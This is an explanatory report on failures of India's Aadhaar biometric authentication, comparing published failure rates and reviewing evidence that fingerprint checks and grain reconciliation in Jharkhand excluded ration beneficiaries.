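# Aadhaar's authentication failures and exclusion errors, and what they teach about auditing government AI identity systems

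## What is Aadhaar, and at what points can it wrongly turn someone away?

Aadhaar is India's 12-digit identity number. A central database links each number to one person's ten fingerprints, two iris scans, photograph and a few personal details. A ration shop, bank or government office can submit a number and a newly scanned fingerprint to check whether the fingerprint matches the record. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a statutory body, issues the numbers and runs the database.

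About 1.34 billion people held a live Aadhaar number in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). More than 3,100 benefit-transfer schemes and over 360 public services used Aadhaar. Traffic is still growing. Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026) reported that in September 2026 UIDAI's chairman, Neelkantha Mishra, put it at about 100 million checks a day and said the authority was preparing for 250 to 300 million.

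*Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a report by India's official auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, traces the idea of Aadhaar to a 2006 project for families below the poverty line. At the time, people proved their identity with a driving licence, a voter card or whatever else they had, and some had nothing. Officials could not easily verify such papers, which left room for fraud and for losses in welfare schemes. The government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009. UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar number in September 2010, and Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016.

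Enrolment is voluntary in law, but a household that lives on government benefits has no real choice. The government made the number a condition for one welfare scheme after another, including subsidised food and the wages of the rural job-guarantee scheme, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld this for benefits that central funds pay for. Pensioners also use Aadhaar to prove that they are still alive, through a digital life certificate that *A Comprehensive Survey of Aadhar & Security Issues* (Pali, Krishania and colleagues, 2020) lists among the system's main uses.

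Food is the largest of these programmes. The Public Distribution System (PDS) costs about 1% of GDP and sells grain through more than 527,000 ration shops, according to Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). An eligible household has a ration card that lists its members. For each member, it can buy 5 kg of grain a month at 3 rupees a kilogram for rice and 2 for wheat, which is 80–90% below the market price. A dealer who diverts grain to the open market can sell it for five to ten times the ration price. Muralidharan and colleagues cite an estimate that 42% of the grain did not reach the intended households in 2011–12.

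Dealers used to check only the ration card, so a neighbour could collect rations for someone too ill to walk, and a dealer could record sales to people who never came. Requiring a fingerprint makes both harder.

### One card-holder's path through the system

Take an invented case: Sunita, a farm labourer in the eastern state of Jharkhand, whose household has a ration card.

She first has to enrol. UIDAI authorises registrars, such as government departments and banks, which often hand the work to enrolment agencies. An operator types in her name, date of birth, gender and address (a mobile number is optional), photographs her and scans her fingers and eyes. Farm work wears down fingerprints, and after four failed attempts to get a good print, the operator may save a poor one, a step UIDAI calls "forced capture". UIDAI allows this to avoid excluding people, which is a fair reason, since the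 law entitles every resident to a number. However, *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by UIDAI engineers, notes that a later check against a poor stored print will probably fail whatever matching software is used. In 2018–19 residents updated 30.4 million biometric records, and more than 73% of these were voluntary updates, for which the resident pays. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India took that as a sign that the original scans were often bad, and objected that people were paying for a fault that was not theirs.

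UIDAI next searches its whole database to see whether Sunita already has a number, a step called de-duplication. It compares her personal details with those on file, then her biometrics. If one vendor's software flags her as a duplicate, a second vendor's software checks the result, and staff review the cases that remain. An honest applicant can be refused at this step because her scans resemble someone else's. By March 2019 UIDAI had issued 8.9 million numbers through manual de-duplication and 1.11 billion through software alone. It also has a "whitelisting" procedure for genuine applicants who have been refused, but they have to know that they can complain. The process also misses some duplicates, and by November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers.

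Sunita needs more than an Aadhaar number to get rice. Someone must also enter the number in the PDS's list of beneficiaries, a step known as seeding. Households in Jharkhand did this at special camps or at a block or district office; the ration dealer had no part in it. Three months before the state began introducing fingerprint checks in August 2016, between a fifth and a quarter of ration cards had no Aadhaar number attached. When the dealer types in a card number, the device displays only the household members whose Aadhaar numbers are on the list. If only her husband's number is listed and he has left to find work, Sunita cannot try a scan. If a clerk has mistyped a digit of her number, the system will compare her fingerprint with a stranger's record and correctly report a mismatch.

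If her name does appear, the dealer selects it and she puts a finger on the scanner. The scan may fail because she places her finger badly or because it is dirty. UIDAI's *Circular No 09 of 2020* (2020) tells organisations to keep the scanner on a clean, stable surface, to let people try other fingers, and to find out in advance which finger works best for those who authenticate often. In an answer to the Parliament of India, the government attributed fingerprint failures to old age, manual labour and the "biometric lock", a safety setting that holders use to block the use of their own biometrics and may forget to turn off. A liveness check can also wrongly reject a real finger as fake.

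The device encrypts the scan and sends it to the organisation that wants the check, known as the requesting entity. That organisation signs the request and forwards it to the central database through a licensed intermediary with a secure line. A lost connection at any point ends the attempt. In Jharkhand, 81% of shops had devices that worked only online. Another 15% had offline devices that stored the fingerprint for later upload, so no one could fail a match at the counter.

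The server compares the scan with the record under Sunita's number and returns a signed yes or no. In an e-KYC ("know your customer") check, it also returns her details. A refusal comes with an error code. Pali and colleagues give code 300 for biometrics that did not match, and codes in the 500s for faulty encryption or an outdated message format. The first is a problem with a finger and the others are problems with software, but Sunita cannot tell them apart unless someone explains. The 2020 circular asks organisations to pass the reason on.

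After three failures in a row, she could ask for a one-time password by text message. That works only for people with a phone and a registered number, which enrolment never required. Jharkhand gave dealers no manual override when it introduced the devices, although under the Aadhaar Act an eligible person must not lose the benefit because a check failed.

A successful check does not guarantee that someone receives all their grain. Muralidharan and colleagues found that people "signed" with their fingerprints for more grain than they received. UIDAI can count failed scans, but its records cannot show this shortfall or the meals missed after a failed check, because it keeps no information on the purpose of a check.

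### How the matching threshold trades one error for another

No two scans of the same finger are identical, because pressure, angle, sweat and small cuts change the image. So the software calculates how alike two scans are and compares the result with a threshold. In the fingerprint model that Koner and colleagues describe, a neural network turns each print into a list of 192 numbers. The score for two prints *u* and *v* is *s* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*₁₉₂*v*₁₉₂, and the answer is yes if *s* reaches the threshold *t*.

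The software can make two kinds of error. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise the right person, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine comparisons that it rejects. The World Bank gives the example of a finger that only partly covers the sensor. A false match occurs when the software accepts the wrong person, and the false match rate is the share of impostor comparisons that it accepts. If the scans and software stay the same, raising the threshold can only reduce false matches and increase false non-matches. The figures below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

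| Threshold | Genuine people rejected, per 1,000 scans | Impostors accepted, per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 60 | 80 | 1 |

Nearly everyone who comes to a ration shop is genuine, so the thresholds of 50 and 60 that look reasonable in the table would reject far more genuine scans than impostors' scans. Say that the shops in an area handle 100,000 scans a month, 100 of them by impostors. At a threshold of 60, the software rejects 7,992 genuine scans and probably stops every impostor. At 40, it rejects 999 genuine scans and lets two impostors through. The stricter setting therefore rejects about 7,000 more genuine scans to stop two more impostors. A lax check might attract more impostors, which would strengthen the case for the stricter setting, but testing the software can't settle that because it depends on how people behave.

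In tests by Koner and colleagues, a single finger gave 97% correct matches at a false match rate of 0.01%, so the software rejected 3 in 100 genuine comparisons and accepted 1 in 10,000 false ones. Failure rates in the field also include other problems, from dead connections to mistyped numbers. If every attempt failed independently, only 27 people in a million would fail three times in a row. But attempts are not independent. The same engineers point out that the quality of one person's fingerprints tends to be similar across fingers, so a labourer with one worn finger probably has ten. Retries therefore help people with poor prints much less than people who were just unlucky.

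All of this concerns authentication, which compares a person with the single record under the number they give. De-duplication, a one-to-many search, is far harder. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) calculates that at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, one thumbprint would match about 100,000 records in a database of a billion people. Aadhaar's database is larger, with 1.55 billion records. That is more than the number of live holders, partly because UIDAI does not delete the records of people who have died.

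Engineers must set the threshold very high to keep false alarms rare in such a search, so the software misses real duplicates that score below it. Koner and colleagues searched 20 million records and allowed a false alarm for 1 new applicant in 1,000. The software missed 60% of the known duplicates with one finger, 1.3% with all ten, and a small fraction of 1% when the face and both irises were added. This is why Sunita gives ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph at enrolment but only one fingerprint at the shop.

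The two tasks also differ in whom an error hurts. At the ration shop, a false non-match turns away the right person. During de-duplication, a false match can leave an honest applicant without a number, while a false non-match lets someone obtain two.

### When an error reaches the benefit

Whether a scan succeeds is a separate question from whether the person receives their grain. An exclusion error occurs when an entitled person does not receive the benefit. An inclusion error occurs when a benefit goes to someone who is not entitled to it or does not exist. Leakage is the part of what the government disburses that does not reach beneficiaries.

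If Sunita's first scan fails and her second succeeds, the software has made an error but has not excluded her. She can also go without food when the software works correctly, because no one ever linked her Aadhaar number to her ration record.

Exclusion and leakage can overlap. Suppose the government sends a shop 1,000 kg of grain and card-holders take home 800 kg, so leakage is 20%. Perhaps the dealer drew 50 kg in a dead man's name, which is an inclusion error, and sold another 150 kg that belonged to Sunita and her neighbours after telling them the machine had refused them. Now suppose the 150 kg stays on the shelf instead, and the government deducts it from the next delivery. Spending and leakage both fall, but Sunita still does not get her grain. A fall in spending after Aadhaar's introduction therefore does not by itself show that fraud has fallen. Muralidharan and colleagues note this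 weakness in official claims of savings.

### Which parts are AI

Only parts of Aadhaar are AI. The matching is probabilistic, and much of it now uses machine learning. UIDAI initially left faces out of de-duplication because a 2009 pilot study found face recognition too inaccurate, but it now uses them for both de-duplication and authentication. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *The Invisible Shield* (2026), UIDAI has developed AI models for fingerprints, faces and irises, had upgraded de-duplication for several states by February 2026, and was extending the upgrade to the rest of the country. UIDAI also uses the fingerprint neural network in everyday authentication, alongside a vendor's software.

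Spoof detection also uses machine learning. UIDAI added an AI liveness check to fingerprint authentication on 28 February 2023, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication*. Such a check has its own threshold. The fingerprint model that Koner and colleagues tested on enrolment scanners caught 99.5% of fakes and wrongly rejected 0.5% of live fingers.

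Seeding and the cancellation of ration cards are ordinary database work, in which a clerk or a script adds or removes an entry. Neither involves learning or probability, but either can stop Sunita's rations as surely as a failed scan can.

A fairness audit tests whether a system's errors or decisions fall unequally on different groups. For Aadhaar's fingerprint software, an auditor might take pairs of scans known to come from the same person, with some pairs from farm labourers and others from office workers, and compare the two groups' false non-match rates at the same threshold.

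## How often does authentication fail, and why do the published rates differ?

Published failure rates for Aadhaar authentication run from about 1% to 49%. Part of that spread exists because checks failed more often in some places than in others, but much of it comes from whether failures are counted by scan, by person, or by ration card, which a whole family shares.

### The figures on record

The highest rates come from the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2016-17* (2017), which put the failure rate at 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan, 6% in Gujarat and 5% in Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh. The survey gave these estimates in a single sentence and did not say what they were percentages of. It came out five months after Jharkhand began fingerprint checks, so the 49% probably reflects the system's first months there.

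In 2018, UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, presented national authentication figures to the Supreme Court, which was hearing a challenge to Aadhaar. According to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time* (2018), the success rate for government services on slide 42 of his presentation was 88% in 2018, down from 96.4% in 2013. The rate for private services, such as banks and telecom companies, improved over the same years.

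The petitioners' lawyers then asked for failure rates by state and by type of scan. UIDAI replied that it had no state figures because it does not track where an authentication takes place. Its national figures, given in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018), counted Aadhaar numbers, and therefore people. Of the 616.4 million people who had used a fingerprint, 37 million (6.00%) had failed. Of the 10.9 million who had used an iris scan, 927,000 (8.54%) had failed.

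In July 2018, an MP asked for the failure rate in every year since 2013. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018) gave the share of transactions in which the biometric matched: 93.8% in 2013, 95.0% in 2014, 90.9% in 2015, 91.1% in 2016, 94.5% in 2017 and 93.5% in the first three months of 2018. Two years later, UIDAI gave the Comptroller and Auditor General of India much lower success rates for fingerprint transactions, 70–72% in 2016–17 and 74–76% in 2019–20, but did not show the auditors how it had calculated them.

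Two studies from the Indian School of Business counted ration cards instead. Singh and Chhatre (2019), in *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, found that 94,030 of 3.77 million cards, or 2.5%, failed between 1 and 16 December 2017. Singh and Chhatre (2018), in *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi*, reported that 19,482 of about 1.55 million cards, or 1.3%, failed in March 2018.

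A survey from the same period found that authentication failures excluded 1.2% of ration beneficiaries in Rajasthan, according to Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar* (a lakh is 100,000).

The newest national rates are in UIDAI's *Unlocking face authentication* (2024), a guide for organisations that want to add face checks. UIDAI gave success rates of 81% for fingerprint transactions, 81% for iris and 84% for face. In a footnote, it said that these are shares of all transactions, that one person may account for several attempts, and that a failure does not necessarily mean someone was denied service.

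| Period | Place | What the rate counts | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Jharkhand | Not stated | 49% | Ministry of Finance |
| 2016–17 | Rajasthan | Not stated | 37% | Ministry of Finance |
| 2016–17 | Gujarat | Not stated | 6% | Ministry of Finance |
| 2016–17 | India | Fingerprint transactions | 28–30% | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
| 2017 | India | Biometric transactions | 5.5% | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
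| December 2017 | Andhra Pradesh | Ration cards | 2.5% | Singh and Chhatre |
| 2017–18 | Rajasthan | Ration beneficiaries excluded by a failed check | 1.2% | Moneylife |
| 2018 | India, government services | Authentications, perhaps after same-day retries | 12% | The Quint |
| Reported 2018 | India | People using fingerprints | 6.00% | Supreme Court of India |
| Reported 2018 | India | People using iris scans | 8.54% | Supreme Court of India |
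| March 2018 | Delhi | Ration cards | 1.3% | Singh and Chhatre |
| 2019–20 | India | Fingerprint transactions | 24–26% | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
| 2024 | India | Fingerprint transactions | 19% | UIDAI |
| 2024 | India | Iris transactions | 19% | UIDAI |

The reported failure rate for fingerprint transactions fell from 28–30% to 19% in about seven years, so fingerprint authentication has become more reliable if UIDAI counted transactions the same way each time. UIDAI reported about 1.5 billion fingerprint transactions a month in 2024. At a 19% failure rate, about 285 million of them failed each month, but the number of people involved is unknown.

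Officials have given no newer rate. In July 2022 an MP asked what the government was doing about a failure rate of "over eighteen per cent". In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure of Biometric Authentication* (2022), the minister described operator training and iris scanners, but neither confirmed nor disputed the number. In March 2026 the ministry listed causes of failure without saying how common they were. That month the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) reported 165.7 billion authentications up to November 2025, but no failure rate. UIDAI told the committee that it was moving every fingerprint scanner to a more secure type, so even the 2024 rates may be out of date.

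Old figures are still cited in place of current ones. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* gives a national failure rate of 6.5% and says it has not changed in over a decade. The 6.5% matches the ministry's figure for the first three months of 2018, but the rates in the ministry's series varied between 5% and 9%.

UIDAI told the Supreme Court of India that its biometric system was 99.86% accurate. This figure matches a result from UIDAI (2012), which studied 84 million enrolments and reported that the system failed to enrol 0.14% of people and so could uniquely identify the other 99.86%. That result measures enrolment, not how often a single finger will match at a ration shop.

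### Attempts, people and cards

UIDAI's answers to Parliament and to the auditors are inconsistent. According to the ministry, 91.1% of biometric transactions matched in 2016 and 94.5% in 2017, but the auditors' report gives a success rate of 70–72% for fingerprint transactions in 2016–17. Iris scans were too rare to explain the gap.

A more likely explanation is how retries are counted. Pandey told the Supreme Court that UIDAI counts an authentication as a success even if it follows several failures on the same day, The Quint reported. Suppose that 29% of attempts fail and that everyone who fails tries once more. If the attempts are independent, 8.4% of people fail both times, and the success rate rises from 71% to nearly 92%. The ministry may have counted this way, although it described its figures as transactions and didn't explain how it calculated them.

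If the 12% on Pandey's slide was calculated by the same rule, then in 12% of cases the person got no match at all that day, which is much worse than 12% of scans failing.

The number of people who can never authenticate depends on whether failures are spread evenly or recur among the same people. Suppose 24% of first attempts fail, close to the rate UIDAI gave the auditors for 2019–20, and everyone may try three times.

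If every attempt by everyone carries an independent 24% risk, the share of people who fail three times running is 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0138, or 1.4%. Now suppose that 10% of people have badly worn fingers and fail 96% of the time, while everyone else fails 16% of the time. The first-attempt failure rate is the same as before:

0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.24

But the share of people who fail three times is now:

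0.10 × 0.96³ + 0.90 × 0.16³ = 0.0885 + 0.0037 = 0.0922, or 9.2%

In a village of 1,000 people, 92 people instead of 14 would fail three times, and 88 of those 92 would have worn fingers.

Counting the same visits in other ways gives different rates. The last row below assumes that each ration card has two members, that both go to the shop, and that their results are independent.

| What the rate counts | Everyone fails 24% of the time | 10% fail 96% of the time, the rest 16% |
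|---|---|---|
| First attempts that fail | 24% | 24% |
| All attempts that fail, with up to three each | 24% | 33% |
| People who fail three times | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| Cards on which both members fail three times | 0.02% | 0.8% |

In the right-hand column, the same thousand people have a failure rate of 33%, 24%, 9.2% or 0.8%, depending on what is counted, and all four figures are correct. The rate for all attempts is the highest because people with worn fingers keep trying, which adds more failures. The rate for cards is the lowest because a second family member can authenticate when the first fails. The rate for real families would probably be higher than 0.8%, since a husband and wife who both work in the fields may both have worn fingers, and a widow who lives alone has nobody to send in her place.

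UIDAI's early trials are evidence that failures cluster. It ran eight trials with 50,000 people over nine months. NIST, the US standards agency, hosts slides from around 2012 on the results, though the presenter did not speak for UIDAI. When people used their best finger, 4.94% failed on one attempt. If attempts were independent, about 0.01% would have failed three in a row, but 2.47% did, roughly 200 times as many. About half of those who failed once therefore failed twice more.

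The pattern is weaker among cards in Andhra Pradesh. Singh and Chhatre found that 5,264 cards failed in both November and December 2017. If failures had been random, and if November's rate was also about 2.5%, about 2,350 cards would have failed in both months. Repeat failures were therefore more than twice as common as they would have been by chance, yet about 94% of the cards that failed in December were not repeats. A different family member may have gone the second time, or some families that failed in November may not have tried again by mid-December, in which case the count would miss them.

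The results of the two ration card studies can't be read as failure rates for individual scans. In Delhi, Singh and Chhatre also reported failure rates of 0.5% for fingerprint authentication and 2% for iris. These rates are so far below UIDAI's national transaction failure rates that they probably describe the final result of each visit, after any retries.

UIDAI's 6% for fingerprints is a share of people, but its answer to the court did not say what period it covered or define a failed ID. The figure more likely counts people who never got a match during the period than everyone who failed at least once. More than a quarter of transactions failed, so far more than 6% of people should have had at least one failure, unless a small group produced nearly all of them. If the figure does count people who never got a match, fingerprints did not work at all for about 37 million people.

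Rajasthan has the widest gap between two rates for one state, with 37% in the Economic Survey and 1.2% in the survey that Moneylife reported. The two are compatible if the 37% counts failed attempts, since the 1.2% counts only people who lost their rations because of a failure. Many people who fail once will succeed on a retry, send a relative or use a fallback. The 1.2% is also an average over all beneficiaries, so the rate may be much higher among people with worn fingerprints.

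The government has an objection to all of these rates. In its 2018 answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology argued that a "No" from the server is not a failed authentication, because it correctly reports that the data sent did not match the record. The person might be an impostor, or someone might have typed the wrong number. The distinction is fair, since no field figure for Aadhaar covers only comparisons between people and their own records. But it is hard to believe that a fifth of the people who put a finger on a scanner are impostors, and a labourer still needs a way to get her grain when the dealer mistypes her number.

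### Why scans fail

Fingerprint software typically compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Worn or aged fingers have fewer clear minutiae.

Failure rates depend on which finger people use. In trials described in slides hosted by NIST, 13–17% of genuine attempts failed on one scanner when people used the right index finger or right thumb, but 2% failed when each person used the finger that matched best. UIDAI calls the test that finds this finger "best finger detection", and Singh and Chhatre suggested making it compulsory for everyone eligible for rations. In August 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* still described the test as something that UIDAI encourages.

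In the trials, 93.63% of people could authenticate with one finger and 4.50% needed two. The remaining 1.87% could not authenticate by fingerprint at all. If that share held for all 1.34 billion Aadhaar holders today, that would be about 25 million people.

Failure rates also depend on the scanner. UIDAI tested 27 combinations of scanner and software but left the bad ones out of its failure rates. The 4.94% above is an average over the 14 good ones, and the best were twice as accurate as that. The headline failure rate, under 2.5% with one finger, also left out the 1.87% of people whose fingers did not work. Ration shops screen out neither bad scanners nor these people. This helps explain how UIDAI could measure 98% accuracy for fingerprints in 2012 and report a success rate of 70–72% for transactions a few years later.

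Some authentications fail because the fingerprint saved at enrolment was poor. UIDAI told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that it could not tell from its end whether a given failure came from a poor enrolment print, a misplaced finger, a wrong number or a faulty device. It had not analysed the reasons for failures because, it said, it had no figures by state.

The ration-shop records have the same limitation. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric mismatch accounted for 92% of failures, and the other 8% included invalid Aadhaar numbers and records with no biometric data. But a mismatch can result from a dirty scanner, a worn finger or a poor original print, and Singh and Chhatre complained that UIDAI's error reports do not separate these causes. Someone who only needs to wipe the scanner therefore gets the same error message as someone whose fingerprints will never work.

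The 92% figure also doesn't apply to Aadhaar as a whole. According to UIDAI, people in the industry attribute only 10–15% of failed transactions to biometric mismatch in the Aadhaar Enabled Payment System, which lets people withdraw money from a bank account with a fingerprint. A payment requires more than a fingerprint match, so it can fail in more ways.

Iris scans were meant to solve the problem of worn fingers, and in UIDAI's 2012 trial they were 99% accurate, slightly better than fingerprints. But in the figures UIDAI gave the court, a higher share of people failed with an iris scan than with a fingerprint, and in 2024 the two had the same success rate for transactions. One possible reason is that many people try an iris scan only because their fingerprints have already failed, and these people are likely to be older. Iris scanners are also harder to use, and UIDAI acknowledges that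 they take some skill. It also acknowledges that they cost about 3,500 rupees, compared with 2,000 for a fingerprint scanner, which gives shops little reason to buy one.

Some failures do not involve biometrics. In Delhi, UIDAI's servers answered more than 97% of successful biometric requests within two seconds. But Singh and Chhatre found that on busy days the shops' devices often could not reach the state's ration server, which holds the list of cards. Most days in the first half of the month are busy because people collect their grain then. A request that stalls at the ration server may never reach UIDAI, in which case UIDAI's failure rate will not include it.

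One-time passwords, an alternative to scanning, can fail more often than scans. In Delhi, 18% of authentications by one-time password failed, compared with 0.5% by fingerprint. Some of the difference may come from who used passwords, since people with good fingerprints don't need a password.

*Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026) summarises a parliamentary committee's July 2026 report. The committee found that connection problems persisted, although by then 99.6% of ration shops had electronic devices that could also work offline. It asked for a plan for every shop with no network.

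### Who fails

Every official account of the causes identifies old people and manual labourers as the groups affected. The committee that Joseph summarises found that biometrics kept failing for both groups. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that MPs from several parties had warned in Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that faulty fingerprint and iris scans kept people from subsidised food and from work under the rural job scheme. When the state of Maharashtra set up a debt-relief scheme for farmers in 2026, it needed a special procedure for elderly farmers and others whose fingerprints a scanner cannot record, according to Gajbhiye's *Latur*.

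Nobody has published national figures on how authentication failure varies with age. The closest is a remark in UIDAI's written reply to the Supreme Court. According to Identity Week, UIDAI said there was no evidence that successful authentication depends on age, but also said that people over 70 had "slightly higher" failure rates with fingerprints. It gave no figures, so "slightly" could mean 7% instead of 6%, or something much larger.

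Disabled people are also missing from the figures. The petitioners asked UIDAI what would happen to someone with leprosy, which can destroy the fingertips. UIDAI answered that they could use an iris scan, or a mobile phone if neither fingers nor eyes worked, and that otherwise the office providing the service must have its own fallback. It did not say how many people were in this position or how often the alternatives worked for them.

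The only breakdowns available are by type of scan and by place. In Andhra Pradesh, the failure rate for ration cards was 5.2% in YSR Kadapa district and 5.1% in Vizianagaram, about twice the state average. East Godavari had the most failures, 14,307 cards. Within districts, the number of failures did not closely follow the number of cards, so local factors contributed, perhaps the scanners, the dealers or the kind of work people do. Singh and Chhatre called for a closer study of mismatches.

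No one appears to have published national failure rates by age, sex, occupation or disability, a gap Policy Circle also criticises. There are no rates by welfare scheme either, because UIDAI does not record what an authentication is for. In 2025 an MP asked whether any survey had measured how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits because of failed authentication. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology listed the ways to authenticate but gave no figures.

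Some of these gaps would be easier to close than others. UIDAI holds each person's date of birth, gender and address, so it could presumably calculate failure rates by age, sex and home state, even without knowing where a scan took place. It does not collect occupations, so to find out how often farm labourers fail authentication, someone would have to link authentication records to another list, such as the register of the rural job scheme, or go to the shops and ask.

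## How many people lost benefits when ration shops began to require fingerprints?

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million people in Jharkhand lost access to their rations at some point during the state's Aadhaar reforms. About 300,000 lost access when shops began to check fingerprints, and the other 1.2 to 1.7 million did in July 2017, when the state started using the records from those checks to decide how much grain to send each shop. The estimate covers 17 of the state's 24 districts, which had 15.1 million ration beneficiaries, so 10–13% of them lost at least a month's rations. The final version of the study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, has the same total.

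### How the experiment worked

To find out how many people lost benefits because of the fingerprint checks, researchers had to know what would have happened without them. Counting failed scans was not enough, because some people got no grain even before there were scanners.

Jharkhand already planned to put a fingerprint device in every ration shop, and it agreed to do so in random order across 132 sub-districts in ten districts. Shops in 87 sub-districts got their devices around August 2016, and shops in the other 45 got theirs in April and May 2017. Because the order was random, the two groups differed only by chance between January and March 2017, apart from the fingerprint checks. The state followed the plan closely. In the early sub-districts, 91% of households said their shop was using the device, compared with 6% in the late ones.

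Muralidharan and colleagues compared government records of the grain and other goods sent to each of 8,924 shops with what beneficiary households reported receiving. They drew a panel of 3,840 households at random from the official lists and interviewed them up to four times. The difference between the amounts sent and received is leakage. The researchers valued the goods at the market price minus the ration price, which is what a family saved on them. By that measure, the average household was entitled to benefits worth 595 rupees a month, or 14% of the rural poverty line for a family of that size.

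In the areas still using paper, the government sent goods worth 579 rupees per household each month and households received goods worth 463, so leakage was 20%. Most of the leakage came from the 15% of households that got nothing in any given month. The others got 94% of what they were due. Of the households that never collected anything, only 1% said they had not tried because they did not need the food. Few of the households that got nothing were fictitious, since at most 3% of the cards in the sample belonged to people who did not exist. The fraud that a fingerprint check is best at stopping, a dealer drawing grain in the name of such a person, was therefore already rare in Jharkhand.

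### The effect of fingerprint checks alone

The checks did not reduce leakage. Leakage rose by an estimated 14 rupees per card a month, which could be due to chance, and the data rule out any fall of more than 1.7% of the value sent. The state kept sending every shop its full allocation whatever the device recorded, so a dealer who had kept back a fifth of the grain under the paper system could continue to do so.

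Collecting rations cost the average household in the paper areas 41 rupees a month, including fares and lost working time, and the fingerprint checks added 7 rupees, or 17%. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household a month. The devices also cost the state about 6 rupees per card a month.

The average household received about as much food as before, and its diet did not measurably change. But the share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, from 15% to about 17%. Muralidharan and colleagues multiplied this rise by the number of beneficiaries in the areas that had the devices, and estimated that 296,000 people lost benefits. This figure is quite uncertain, and a conventional 95% range would run from about zero to roughly 600,000 people. If the checks had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than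 one experiment in ten (*p* < 0.1), whereas researchers usually require fewer than one in twenty.

The result is clearer for the households most at risk, the 23% that had no member's Aadhaar number linked to their ration card before the rollout. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by half, or 10 percentage points. Averaged over all households, that is a rise of 2.3 points, so this group accounts for nearly the whole effect. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest.

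In Jharkhand, the requirement to have a linked number seems to have excluded more people than failed scans did. Nobody could fail a fingerprint match in shops with offline devices, yet the harm was no greater in online shops than in offline ones, and no greater where the phone signal was weak. Offline shops still required a linked number. The news site The Wire described them as working almost exactly as they had with the old paper register, except that people without Aadhaar could get no rations.

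This comparison is weaker than the main one because the state did not choose at random which shops got offline devices. It also does not rule out harm from failed scans. Seeded households also made wasted trips, and a household whose fingerprints work only every other month shows up in the average as a small loss.

### How the state tried to recover the missing grain

In July 2017 Jharkhand began the second phase, called reconciliation. Until then, the state had sent each shop enough grain for every card on its list. It then began subtracting the grain that the shop should still have had in stock, according to the device's records.

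Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 1,000 kg a month, and the dealer receives 1,000 kg but hands out only 850. After eight months, the device shows 1,200 kg in stock. In the first month of reconciliation the state sends nothing, because on paper the dealer has more than enough. If the grain is there, he hands out 850 kg of it, and the next month the state sends 650 kg to bring his stock back to 1,000. From the third month it sends 850 kg, so it no longer loses 150 kg a month. But if he has been selling the surplus, he has no grain in the first month and his customers go without.

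The state applied the rule to all records since each shop first switched on its device. Shops in the early areas had about eleven months of records and shops in the late areas about two, so the randomised rollout also randomised how much grain dealers appeared to owe. The table gives the results for rice and wheat, the only goods the state reconciled.

| | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|
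| Unsold grain on record per shop, end of June 2017 | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in value of grain sent, July 2017 | 37% | 19% |
| Part of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 34% | 22% |
| Average fall in value of grain sent, July–October 2017 | 17% | 9% |
| Part of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of beneficiaries receiving nothing | 13 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |

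The rest of each fall came from reduced leakage. Reconciliation therefore took grain away from dealers who had been diverting it, which the fingerprint checks alone had not done, but it also took food from people who were entitled to it. The estimate ranges from 1.2 to 1.7 million people, depending on whether the districts outside the experiment had received their devices early or late.

A recorded fingerprint also did not prove that a card-holder had received the full ration. Card-holders had a reason to sign for more grain than they received. If they did not sign for the full amount, the state would send the shop less grain the next month, and there would be less to share.

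Dealers and beneficiaries complained, and officials granted repeated exemptions. The state suspended reconciliation after four months and did not resume it until August 2018, after the study's data ended.

### Was the harm avoidable?

Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the exclusion on how Jharkhand managed the change. The state introduced the checks in under six months, gave dealers no way to override the device for a household with no linked number, and then held them to account for grain that many had already sold. They argue that leakage could have fallen without hurting beneficiaries if the state had provided an override, allowed more time to link numbers, and not held shops to account for the earlier grain.

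The evidence for the fresh start comes from the differences between the two groups of shops. In July the average household lost 62 rupees' worth of grain in the early areas and 20 in the late ones. If the loss falls in a straight line with the amount of unsold grain on record, it reaches zero for a shop with about 1,300 kg, so a shop that started with none should cause no loss. The paper's own calculation works on the same principle but is more careful and uses all four months. It predicts that a fresh start would have cut leakage by 77%, while beneficiaries would have received slightly more than before, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

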